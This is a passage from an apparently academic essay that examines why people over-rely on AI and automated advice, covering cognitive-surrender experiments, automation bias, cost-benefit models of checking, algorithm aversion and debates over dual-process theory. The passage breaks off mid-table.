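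A general loss of trust in the chatbot would have made people reject more of its right answers as well. Instead, they followed right advice slightly more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%). They had become better at telling good advice from bad, which fits the dual-process prediction that motivated people check more. It is less clear that they had become more resistant to the chatbot in particular:

| Problems solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
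|---|---|---|---|
| Without payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| With payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy by about 15 points when the chatbot was wrong, but by about 22 points when there was no chatbot. They therefore did not reduce the harm from wrong advice, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them, compared with having no chatbot. People may have rejected more wrong answers simply because they could solve more of the problems themselves. The figures without the chatbot are rough, since they come from only one problem per person.

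The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Feedback might teach people that the chatbot makes mistakes, or that the problems have a catch. A warning of that kind helped some of Meyer and Frederick's participants solve the bat-and-ball problem. Learning that an obvious answer was wrong is a similar warning, whether the answer came from a chatbot or from the person's own intuition.

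Shaw and Nave argue that if people followed the chatbot only because they believed it was accurate, feedback exposing its mistakes should have made them defer to it less. In the pooled analysis, people who had payment and feedback still followed 57.9% of wrong answers, which Shaw and Nave take as a sign that surrender is more than a mental shortcut about accuracy. But participants had little chance to learn from the feedback. Each had the chatbot for six problems, so even someone who consulted it every time would have seen only about three mistakes and three right answers.

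### When nobody asks for the answer

Participants in these experiments chose when to consult the chatbot. Shaw defends this design in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, arguing that showing people an AI's answer is not the same as letting them decide whether, when and how to ask for it. As a result, however, the 79.8% describes only people who chose to ask about that problem. They may have been less sure of their own answer, or more inclined to trust AI, than people who did not ask. Such differences would not bias the comparisons of accuracy between people with and without access, because Shaw and Nave assigned access at random.

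A related set of experiments shows that a language model's wrong answers also influence people who did not ask for them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so the model they used nearly always answered wrongly. Participants could decline to answer any question.

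In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI had to request its answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those with access declined 6%. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. Some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

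| | No AI | AI's answer displayed |
|---|---|---|
| No payment: declined to answer | 35% | 1% |
| No payment: answered correctly | 27% | 7% |
| Payment: declined to answer | 39% | 7% |
| Payment: answered correctly | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, the displayed answers reduced the number of right answers by about three-quarters. This result avoids the two main difficulties with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, because the participants had not chosen to consult the AI and most people would not have found the wrong answers tempting without it.

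People here received money without feedback, which helps answer whether payment alone reduces reliance on AI, a question that Shaw and Nave's third experiment left open. Payment doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's answer, but made no difference among those who didn't. When participants had to ask for advice, those who could earn money asked less often (on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, against 5.44). So payment alone can make people rely less on AI, although remembering a film is a different task from solving a puzzle.

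Dual-process theory needs some adjustment to explain these mistakes. Someone who has never noticed the colour of the turtle cannot work it out by deliberating, so the error is not a failure to override an intuition with the right answer. But by deliberating she could still have realised that she did not know. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people lower their standard for what counts as knowing enough when a fluent answer is available. They acknowledge that people may instead have trusted the AI, or felt that they had less to lose by committing themselves when an answer was available. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

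They also argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants could not have known this, and like Rastogi and colleagues' participants, they may have reasoned sensibly from a false belief about the AI's accuracy.

### More confident, but not much more accurate

Access to the chatbot also made people surer of their answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65.3% among people without the chatbot and 77.0% among people with it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

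Some of this extra confidence was justified, because people with the chatbot were about 5 percentage points more accurate overall. But confidence rose more than accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points (65 − 46) for people working alone and by about 26 (77 − 51) for people with the chatbot.

The third experiment measured confidence after each problem. Confidence averaged 82.2% on problems with the chatbot available and 77.5% on the one problem without it. It was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but people were still more likely to be right when they felt surer.

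The gain in confidence was much larger in the film experiments. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among those who could consult it, although the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. People without AI sometimes declined to answer and presumably reported little confidence when they did, which could explain part of the gap. But they declined only 17% of the questions, and even if they had reported zero confidence each time, their average for the remaining answers would be only about 36.

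Under Thompson's theory, extra confidence might matter because people have less reason to reconsider if a chatbot's answer strengthens their feeling of rightness. These experiments do not test that explanation directly, because participants rated their confidence after they had answered. People can also reasonably feel surer after consulting a source they believe is accurate, so the rise in confidence alone does not show that they had stopped evaluating the answer.

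### Surrender and offloading

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool while still judging the result. Someone who uses a calculator to work out a loan repayment still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people do this without recognising that the machine has made the decision.

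This distinction is useful but close to the older one between using a machine and automation bias. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias concerns specific errors, while surrender is a broader dependence on AI. Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias already covers most of that dependence, because on a reasoning problem the machine's output would replace the person's own reasoning.

Shaw and Nave's way of measuring the distinction has a more serious problem. In the pooled analysis, they counted someone as surrendering if she followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if she rejected it and found the right one:

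| After consulting a chatbot that was wrong | Share | Shaw and Nave's label |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot's answer | 73.2% | Cognitive surrender |
| Rejected it and was right | 19.7% | Cognitive offloading |
| Rejected it and was still wrong | 7.1% | Failed override |

A person who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the problem herself has not necessarily offloaded anything, and a person who gives the chatbot's answer may still have thought about it. Meyer and Frederick's results suggest that many people who check their answer to the bat-and-ball problem do it so roughly that they still accept 10 cents. A chatbot user who makes the same rough check will accept the same wrong answer, and this analysis will count her as having surrendered. The 73.2% is therefore strictly a rate of over-reliance. Records of what people typed to the chatbot, and of how long they spent on its reply,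 would be better evidence of whether they had scrutinised it.

Differences between people give some support to the idea that deliberation matters. In the pooled analysis, people with a higher Need for Cognition and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow a wrong answer instead of correcting it. But people who are good at reasoning also solve more CRT problems unaided, so they may have rejected the tempting answer because they already knew it was wrong. In the second experiment, neither measure predicted whether people who consulted the chatbot would follow it.

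Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor. People who trusted it more consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers. Participants reported their trust after working on the problems, though, so some may have rated the AI highly because they had relied on it. Others, particularly those who had received feedback, may have rated it poorly because they had caught its mistakes.

Other researchers have applied the distinction to education. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. It interprets this pattern as surrender on a large scale, and contrasts it with the use of calculators and spreadsheets, which leave the reasoning to the student. This interpretation is plausible, since a student who copies a whole solution practises very little, but the drop in time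 does not by itself show how much of the reasoning each student handed over.

Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational" and accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

### Is AI a third system?

Shaw and Nave call AI "System 3" and their framework "Tri-System Theory". They define System 3 as reasoning that happens outside the brain, runs automatically, depends on data and responds to its user. In their model, it can supply an answer before a person has formed an intuition, make deliberation seem unnecessary, or prompt deliberation by contradicting what they think. They add System 3 because dual-process theories assume all thinking happens in the brain, while people now routinely use reasoning produced elsewhere.

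An earlier paper, *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024), proposes that AI acts as a "System 0" that processes information before it reaches a person's intuition and deliberation. For instance, a search engine that summarises the web selects and arranges the facts before the reader thinks about them. On this view, AI can influence someone's judgment even if she never asks it for an answer.

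Some of the same researchers have since criticised System 3. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that cognitive surrender is simply deference, which people also show when they accept a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning. They expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce much the same results. Shaw and Nave did not test this, but the experiment in which doctors received incorrect advice labelled as human or AI is consistent with this prediction, because the advice did about equal harm under either label.

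Shaw and Nave compare AI with human experts in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). Nave points out that AI is available at any hour and takes very little effort to use, and Shaw adds that a human expert usually knows only one field. These are good reasons to expect people to defer to AI more often than to each other, but they do not show that deferring to AI involves a different mental process. A phone that gave instant access to a panel of human experts would have the same advantages, and we would not call the panel a new system of the caller's mind.

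Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also object that a person can surrender only to something outside herself, so AI cannot be both what she surrenders to and one of her own mental systems. Shaw and Nave could answer that they explicitly place System 3 outside the brain, but this makes the name misleading. Evans and Stanovich distinguish System 1 from System 2 by whether a mental process needs working memory. A chatbot's calculations are not one of the person's mental processes and do not use her working memory. She still has to decide to ask, read the reply and decide whether to use it, all of which she can do with System 1 and System 2.

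The "autopilot" route in Tri-System Theory, in which a person gives the AI's answer with no internal thinking, shows the difficulty. Anyone who types a chatbot's answer into a box has at least read and understood it. If software submits the answer without the person's involvement, the machine has made the decision, and the theory has no human reasoning to explain.

System 0 avoids some of these objections but has its own problems. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that AI can become part of a person's mind through habitual use, and that System 3 is too narrow because it covers only people who consult a chatbot about a problem. They cite a 2023 experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which a biased AI assisted people with a simulated medical task. The participants kept making the same biased judgments later without the AI's help, which would not be expected if they had only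 surrendered to it momentarily. But people can also pick up a bias from a human teacher or a bad textbook, so the result does not show that the AI had become part of their minds. The result is also compatible with Tri-System Theory, which allows for AI retraining a person's intuitions over time.

The boundaries of System 0 are also hard to draw. According to Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, they vary with the technology, the situation and the user's skills, which makes it difficult to design an experiment that could disprove the theory. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?* (Communications of the ACM), Julian Jara-Ettinger questions how deeply AI has changed people, asking whether those who do not use ChatGPT are really "that different" from those who do.

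## Can over-reliance be explained without a failure of deliberation?

Yes, in many cases. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company approves a payment that the company's software wrongly recommended. She may have judged that checking was not worth the trouble. She may have been on the phone and missed a warning sign on the screen. She may have believed, wrongly, that the software hardly ever makes mistakes. Or she may have known that the payment was wrong and approved it because her manager penalises clerks who overrule the software. These explanations make different predictions about what would help:

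| Why she accepted the wrong answer | What should help | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cost more than it was worth to her | Cheaper checks or higher stakes | A reminder to think, if costs and stakes stay the same |
| Her attention was elsewhere | Fewer competing tasks | A bonus for accuracy, if she still has too much to watch |
| She overestimated the software | Learning its true error rate | More time to think |
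| Her employer made overruling it costly | Different rules or targets | Convincing her that the software is wrong |

### When is a check worth making?

On the cost-benefit explanation, people check when checking pays. Let *e* be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, and *L* the loss from accepting one. On average, a check is then worth

*e* × *d* × *L*

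and a person should make it only if it costs less than that. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a check catches half of its errors, and each accepted error costs $100, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 = $1. If it takes $1.50 of the clerk's time, she should not bother. At an error rate of 10% the same check is worth $5, and she should make it. The break-even point is an error rate of 3%.

Over 1,000 answers at the 2% error rate, the totals are:

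| | Never checks | Checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Loss from errors | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $1,500 |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $2,500 |

A clerk who never checks has an over-reliance rate of 100% but comes out $500 ahead. Her policy is the better of the two, even though it fails the stricter definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis cite, which requires her to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

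The clerk could do better by checking selectively. If half of the 20 errors fall among 100 unusual claims, checking only those would cost $150 and prevent about five errors, bringing the total cost down to $1,650. But she can't find the unusual claims by examining every claim closely, because that would mean checking them all. She needs a quick impression that something looks odd, so even a perfectly rational clerk depends on the kind of conflict detection that dual-process theorists attribute to System 1.

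### Lost in a maze

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit explanation in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four possible exits a path through a maze actually reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone had been right 83.5% of the time in pilot studies, so there was no obvious advantage in always following the AI or always ignoring it. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

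Without explanations, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10), as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that explanations would help only where solving the maze unaided took a lot of effort. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes (50 by 50) and made no difference on the easy ones, but the researchers did not find the benefit they expected on the medium mazes. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be right, but the theory does not specify in advance how hard a maze must be. The researchers also found no sign that Need for Cognition affected how much explanations helped on the hard mazes.

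People also over-relied less when the explanation was easier to check. They over-relied more with written directions ("left, up, right") than with a highlighted route, and about as much as with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after going through a wall. Nobody who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it.

To vary the benefit of being right, the researchers paid 114 people a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People over-relied less when the bonus was 50 cents.

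The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum after each choice to find the amount that made the two options equally attractive. People gave up about 19 more credits, worth roughly two cents, for a highlighted route than for written directions.

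These experiments are good evidence that over-reliance responds to incentives and to how easy an answer is to check, but weaker evidence that people choose to over-rely. A blue line through a wall is easy to check, but it is also hard to overlook, so people may have noticed the error without weighing whether checking was worth the effort. Default-interventionist theory also predicts that payment will reduce over-reliance. Some people may have tried to check the suggestion in a large maze and got lost. Paying for an explanation shows that people value it, but doesn't show that they decide whether to check in each maze.

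Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing works by making it harder to rely on the AI. But once people have waited 30 seconds for a suggestion, accepting it is as easy as ever. The wait may instead mean that they give up less by thinking, because they have nothing better to do with the time.

The cost-benefit explanation can also become too flexible, because whenever someone fails to make a worthwhile check, a defender can suppose that the effort was more unpleasant than it looked. Researchers could test the explanation more strongly by measuring how much each person dislikes effort and using that to predict how often the same person follows wrong advice.

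### Physics problems and polling places

The value of checking an AI's answer varies greatly between tasks. Suppose an AI gets 2% of a physicist's calculations wrong, and that repeating a calculation costs $800 of her time and would catch any error. The check is worth making only if an accepted error would cost more than $40,000 ($800 ÷ 0.02). But if her estimate of 2% comes from one mistake in 50 test problems, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, which would lower the threshold to $8,000.

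Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for the deadline to register, and the chatbot gets 10% of such questions wrong. If looking up the rule on an official website takes a dollar's worth of time and catches any error, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than $10 ($1 ÷ 0.10). Missing the deadline is presumably worse than losing $10 for anyone who cared enough to ask.

The formula has a gap, because it assumes that a check never does harm. A physicist who repeats a calculation can make a mistake of her own and reject an answer that was right. Let *f* be the chance that a checker wrongly rejects a right answer, *R* the loss when that happens, and *c* the cost of the check. The net value of checking is then

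*e* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *R* − *c*

Suppose a machine is wrong 2% of the time, and the person checking it catches half of its errors but also rejects 2% of its right answers. Out of 10,000 answers, she catches 100 errors and rejects 196 right answers. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, checking makes the results worse, even if it takes no time or effort. She would do better to defer to the machine, or to take a second look when she disagrees instead of rejecting its answer.

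### Looking without seeing

People who supervise a machine often have other work to do at the same time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on this kind of multitasking and concluded that attention plays a central role in over-reliance. They found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

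Suppose an operator at a power plant glances at a gauge once a minute, and a fault shows on it for 20 seconds. If the timing of the fault has nothing to do with her glances, she will catch one fault in three. If other work lets her look only every two minutes, she will catch one in six. When the gauge has read normal for months, it is also sensible for her to look less often, so she is likely to miss a larger share of faults when they are rarer.

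Competition for attention cannot be the whole explanation. The students in Skitka's study all had the same joystick task and the same gauges, but those with an automated aid missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce than students without an aid did. The aid must have changed how closely its users watched the gauges, probably because they expected it to alert them.

Lyell and colleagues note that some experiments have found automation bias in people doing a single task, although they describe a prevailing view among specialists that it requires several simultaneous tasks. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes earlier research that links automation bias more closely to mental load than to multitasking. The harder it was to verify that a machine was working properly, the more likely people were to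 trust it unduly. This fits an explanation based on limited attention, but the cost-benefit explanation also predicts it, since difficult checks take more effort.

People can look at evidence that an automated system is wrong and fail to take it in, much as a driver can look both ways at a junction and then pull out in front of a motorcycle. Lyell and colleagues infer from such "looking but not seeing" that over-reliance depends partly on how people process information, not only on whether they gather it.

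Looking at the evidence without taking it in is difficult to distinguish from seeing it and deferring to the machine anyway, because a record of eye movements or clicks would look the same. A researcher could hide the display straight after the decision and ask what the gauge had read. A person who deferred should remember that the gauge contradicted the machine, while a person who looked without taking it in should not, and might even report that it agreed. Mosier's pilots gave that sort of answer when they "remembered" signs of fire that had not been there, but they may never have looked at all.

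Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka, however, found that teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, though not the number of unannounced events they missed. We would expect this if omissions come mainly from not looking, because knowing about a type of error does not give people more attention to spare.

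### Overestimating the machine

If the clerk thinks the software is wrong 2% of the time when the true figure is 10%, she will value a check at $1 instead of $5 and skip it. Her reasoning is sound, so more deliberation would lead her to the same conclusion, and she needs better information about the software instead.

People can expect far too much of machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people how well a statistical model would rank the 50 US states by their number of airline passengers. Those who had not seen any forecasts expected the model to get 30.4 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6.0. They overestimated themselves by a larger factor, expecting to get 16.7 right when people actually got 2.2. A group who had seen ten of the model's forecasts alongside the true ranks expected it to get 15.2 right, still more than double the true figure.

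A person's opinion of her own ability matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on earlier models in which reliance depends on how accurate people think they and the machine are, and on what is at stake. Suppose an accountant correctly believes that her software is right 80% of the time. If she would be right 90% of the time on her own but thinks she would be right only 70% of the time, she will defer to the software and do worse than she would have alone.

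Chatbots make these judgments harder because people use them for so many things. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that chatbots' versatility can create an illusion of competence at everything. Someone who knows that a chatbot can solve research problems in physics might reasonably expect it to know the deadline for registering to vote.

Mistaken beliefs could also explain a 2023 incident in which lawyers submitted a court brief citing six non-existent cases generated by a language model. A lawyer can look up six cases quickly, and citing a fictitious one carries a large professional risk, so the effort required is a poor explanation for their not checking. But if the lawyers did not realise that a language model could invent cases, they would have seen no need to check.

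Overestimating a machine does not explain every error, however. Skitka's students underestimated their aid, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Why do people reject good advice?

An explanation of over-reliance should also be consistent with the fact that people often reject good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants predict how successful business students had been, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Those who had first seen how the model's forecasts turned out were less likely to choose the model, and earned less as a result.

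The same thing happened in the airline experiments, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen this comparison were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues call this "algorithm aversion" and argue that people lose confidence more quickly in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake.

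Loss of confidence explains only part of the effect. In one airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Many people therefore turned down a forecaster they rated above themselves.

Effort does not explain the aversion, because participants had to make their own forecasts whichever option they chose. The experiments therefore do not show what people would do if following the model saved them work, as it usually does in real life. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Modifying a forecast takes more effort than accepting it, so a wish to save effort would not predict this result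 either.

Other researchers have found a preference for algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. They then told everyone that another estimate was 163 pounds, attributing it either to an algorithm or to participants in an earlier study, and let them revise their guesses. They measured the advice's influence by dividing how far each person moved by the gap between the first guess and the advice. This averaged 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and to 149 with other people's.

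The label changed neither the number nor the effort of using it, so saving effort cannot explain the difference. Participants must have thought that an algorithm was a better source. Yet even those who thought the advice came from an algorithm relied on it too little. A person should usually move about halfway towards the estimate of one other person chosen at random. Participants should have moved further towards this advice because it was the average of 415 people's guesses, and it was in fact only a pound below the true weight.

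The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model if they had not seen it perform. People may favour algorithms at first and turn against them after seeing them make mistakes. Romeo and Conti report that failures, particularly the first, can severely damage trust. The preference for algorithms also weakened in some of Logg and colleagues' later experiments, when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithms less than other people did, which made them less accurate.

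If users lose trust by noticing errors, over-reliance can sustain itself. A user who accepts a chatbot's mistake without noticing it may count the answer as another success. Someone who catches a mistake may become too suspicious. An explanation based on beliefs can therefore account for both over-reliance and under-reliance, while one based only on saving effort cannot.

### Workload and blame

An employer can produce over-reliance in people who reason well. An official who has to decide 80 benefit claims in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If it takes 15 minutes to check the software's recommendation properly, she can check at most 32 of them.

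The clerk's employer also influences what she gains from checking. In the earlier example, a check was worth $5 at an error rate of 10%. If the customer bears 90% of the loss, the same check is worth only 50 cents to her, so she will not spend $1.50 of her own time on it. She acts reasonably given her incentives, although everyone together would be better off if she checked.

Rules about overruling a machine can lead people to follow advice they believe is wrong. Suppose a hospital requires a written justification from doctors who reject the software's advice, but not from those who accept it. A doctor might examine the evidence carefully, conclude that the software is probably wrong, and follow it anyway to avoid the paperwork or the blame. A researcher who looked only at her decisions would count this as over-reliance. To learn that she disagreed with the software, the researcher would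 also have to ask for her private opinion and guarantee that her employer would never see it.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that organisations can encourage over-reliance by treating AI systems as authoritative, which suggests to staff that oversight is unnecessary or impossible. The law may not help much, because according to Romeo and Conti, European rules such as the AI Act emphasise human oversight but do not adequately address automation bias. Requiring human approval achieves little if reviewers have little time and a quota to meet.

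### Which explanations compete with dual-process theory?

The cost-benefit explanation mostly fits within dual-process theory. Evans and Stanovich already argue that people have to reserve working memory for what matters most, and costs and benefits help specify what that is. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the weighing of costs and benefits as subconscious. If it runs automatically and makes little demand on working memory, it belongs to System 1 by Evans and Stanovich's definition. The remaining dispute is whether the person who did not check made a mistake.

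A user might test 50 of a machine's answers, find one error and decide that further checks are not worthwhile. She has used System 2 to set a policy of not checking, so she has not failed to deliberate, even if she then accepts later answers without thinking. To identify people who follow such a policy, an experimenter could announce that a new version of the machine makes five times as many errors. They should start checking again, while people who have merely got used to agreeing may continue accepting answers unchecked.

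Mistaken beliefs are a more direct alternative to dual-process theory as an explanation of over-reliance, because a person who holds them can deliberate fully and still accept the wrong answer. Both explanations involve a belief that the machine is usually right, but they predict different responses to contrary evidence. A person who deliberates will weigh this evidence against the accuracy she attributes to the machine, so she should reject the advice once the evidence is strong enough. A person who accepts the advice intuitively should be much less sensitive to the strength of the evidence, unless it is so glaring that she notices a conflict.

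Inattention can be part of the dual-process explanation or an alternative to it. If a doctor does not take in the heart tracing, she cannot notice that it conflicts with the software's diagnosis, which helps explain why she does not start to deliberate. But a plant operator who misses a gauge because she is busy elsewhere may not have accepted any answer, so she may have no default to override.

Organisational pressure is an alternative to the dual-process explanation of over-reliance when people privately disagree with the machine but follow it anyway. When the pressure leaves them too little time or reason to think, it is one cause of the failure of deliberation that dual-process theorists describe.

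Most of these rival explanations do not easily account for the pilots who shut down an engine after a false alarm. The pilots knew that the alert message alone was not enough, and checking the other indicators would have taken very little effort. The best alternative to a failure of deliberation is probably limited attention, since a pilot busy flying the aircraft and handling an apparent emergency might miss the other indicators or look at them without taking them in.

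## Are there really two systems?

There are probably not two systems in the popular sense, in which one part of the mind is fast, effortless, unconscious and biased, and another is slow, effortful, conscious and logical. Even Evans and Stanovich, who defend dual-process theory, reject that picture. They claim only that thinking that needs working memory differs in kind from thinking that does not. Critics reply that the difference is only one of degree, or that such a narrow claim predicts very little. The dispute matters here because over-reliance is usually explained as a failure to start deliberating, which is easier to make sense of if deliberation is a separate process than if people simply think more or less hard.

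### Do the features go together?

In 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that the features usually listed for each system do not reliably occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) illustrated this objection with a calculation in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*. Six features with two values each, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the mind had exactly two systems with fixed features, we would observe only two of these combinations.

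David Melnikoff and John Bargh supported this point in 2018 with examples of mental processes that combine features from both lists. An online essay, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, describes several of these, including the first three below. The fourth comes from Sherman and Klein's *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior* (2023).

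| Process | Like System 1 | Like System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled typist writes a sentence | She does not consciously monitor her keystrokes | She types only when she intends to |
| Someone first thinks of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem | He cannot help it | It happens only because he is trying to solve the problem |
| Someone picks up a pattern without being able to state it | The learning is unconscious | It can be slower than learning from a stated rule |
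| Someone suppresses a racial bias | It often works even on tests of automatic reactions | Alcohol and old age weaken it |

The second example is awkward for dual-process theorists because they use the bat-and-ball problem as their standard illustration. A person who reads the problem only to check its spelling will not think of the intuitive answer, 10 cents.

Evans and Stanovich had already answered Keren and Schul. They agree that the features often don't occur together, but point out that no theory in psychology could meet a standard that allows only two of 64 possible combinations of features. They also treat most of the features as typical rather than defining. In 2018 they, De Neys, Valerie Thompson and Gordon Pennycook gave Melnikoff and Bargh a similar answer, adding that a dual-process theory could be based on a single defining feature.

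In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) replied that a defining feature cannot be used to make predictions if it does not correlate with any other feature. If System 2 need not be slower, harder or more accurate than System 1, then knowing that someone used it does not help predict what she will do. They also quoted passages in which the same theorists describe System 1 as fast and System 2 as slow.

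The quotations are embarrassing, but the argument goes too far. If a kind of thinking needs working memory, then filling working memory with something else should disrupt it, whether or not it is slow. Evans and Stanovich cite such a result from De Neys, who used the "Linda problem", in which people read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most people choose the second, which cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People made this mistake much more often when they had to hold something else in memory.

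The narrow theory is therefore easier to defend than the popular one, but it has less support from research on machine advice. Most experiments in that area measured time, effort or confidence, which are side effects in the narrow theory. Few tested mental load directly. Load made no difference to how the medical students responded to faulty alerts, though the manipulation was weak, and it made no difference to anchoring in the replications by Röseler and colleagues.

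### Carelessness is a matter of degree

Speed and effort vary continuously, which seems to count against a sharp division between two systems. Evans and Stanovich respond by distinguishing types of thinking from what they call modes. A clerk can add up a column of figures slowly and carefully, quickly and casually, or anywhere in between, but she uses working memory in every case, so these are all modes of System 2. Questionnaires like Need for Cognition measure where in this range a person tends to be, so a smooth spread of scores does not show that the two types lie on a continuum.

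That reply is sound, but it complicates the usual explanation of over-reliance. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer, thinks "that seems about right" and moves on may have deliberated casually. An experimenter would see the same quick acceptance if the person had not deliberated at all. If much over-reliance is of this kind, people do start to deliberate but stop too soon.

The two types may also be less separate than their names suggest. According to the essay on working memory, System 2 mostly strings together operations that System 1 performs. To multiply 17 by 24, a person might recall that 10 × 24 is 240, hold that number, work out that 7 × 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408. Each step can feel automatic, and only holding and ordering the steps needs working memory. The essay also quotes Evans, who wrote in 2012 that he thinks of System 2 processes as "ad hoc committees" that form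 to deal with a problem and then disband. On this account, a doctor who checks a computer's diagnosis still depends on trained intuitions to recognise each sign on the heart tracing, rather than handing the case to a more logical part of her mind. Careful thought cannot replace any intuitions she lacks.

### The same rule, used two ways

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer make a different objection. They argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules of the form "if this cue, then that judgment", and that a person can apply the same rule intuitively or deliberately.

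Unconscious, instant judgments can also follow rules, as an example from visual perception suggests. Dots shaded at the top look like hollows, while dots shaded at the bottom look like bumps, and turning the page upside down swaps them. The brain seems to apply a rule that assumes a single source of light from above, which was a safe assumption when that source was the sun or the moon.

People can use the recognition heuristic intuitively or deliberately. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players may feel that the famous one will win. A gambler could adopt the same rule after deciding that famous players tend to be good. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer report that people who relied on name recognition alone predicted the winners of Wimbledon men's matches at least as well as the official world rankings did. The rule's accuracy depended on whether fame goes with skill, not on how much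 thought went into choosing the rule.

Evans and Stanovich reply that both kinds of thinking may still work by different mechanisms even if both follow rules, because a programmer can describe any automatic process with rules. They also cite the experiments on belief bias, in which cognitive load made people rely more on belief and less on logic.

But Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's theory can also explain those experiments. It holds that people with little spare mental capacity use only the rules that are easy to apply. Judging whether a conclusion is believable is easier than judging whether it follows logically, so load should make people rely more on belief and less on logic. Load experiments therefore show that some thinking needs more working memory than other thinking, which both sides accept, but they don't show which theory is right.

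People can follow the rule "If the software recommends it, accept it" either automatically or deliberately. A doctor who clicks "accept" out of habit will make the same mistakes as one who follows the software as a considered policy.

### One model for fast and slow decisions

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, went further than arguing that one process could be enough. They wrote one down and tested it. In their experiment, 128 people chose the better of two stocks 60 times, using predictions by four experts whose past records were on the screen. One of the problems was this:

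| | Right in the past | Stock A | Stock B |
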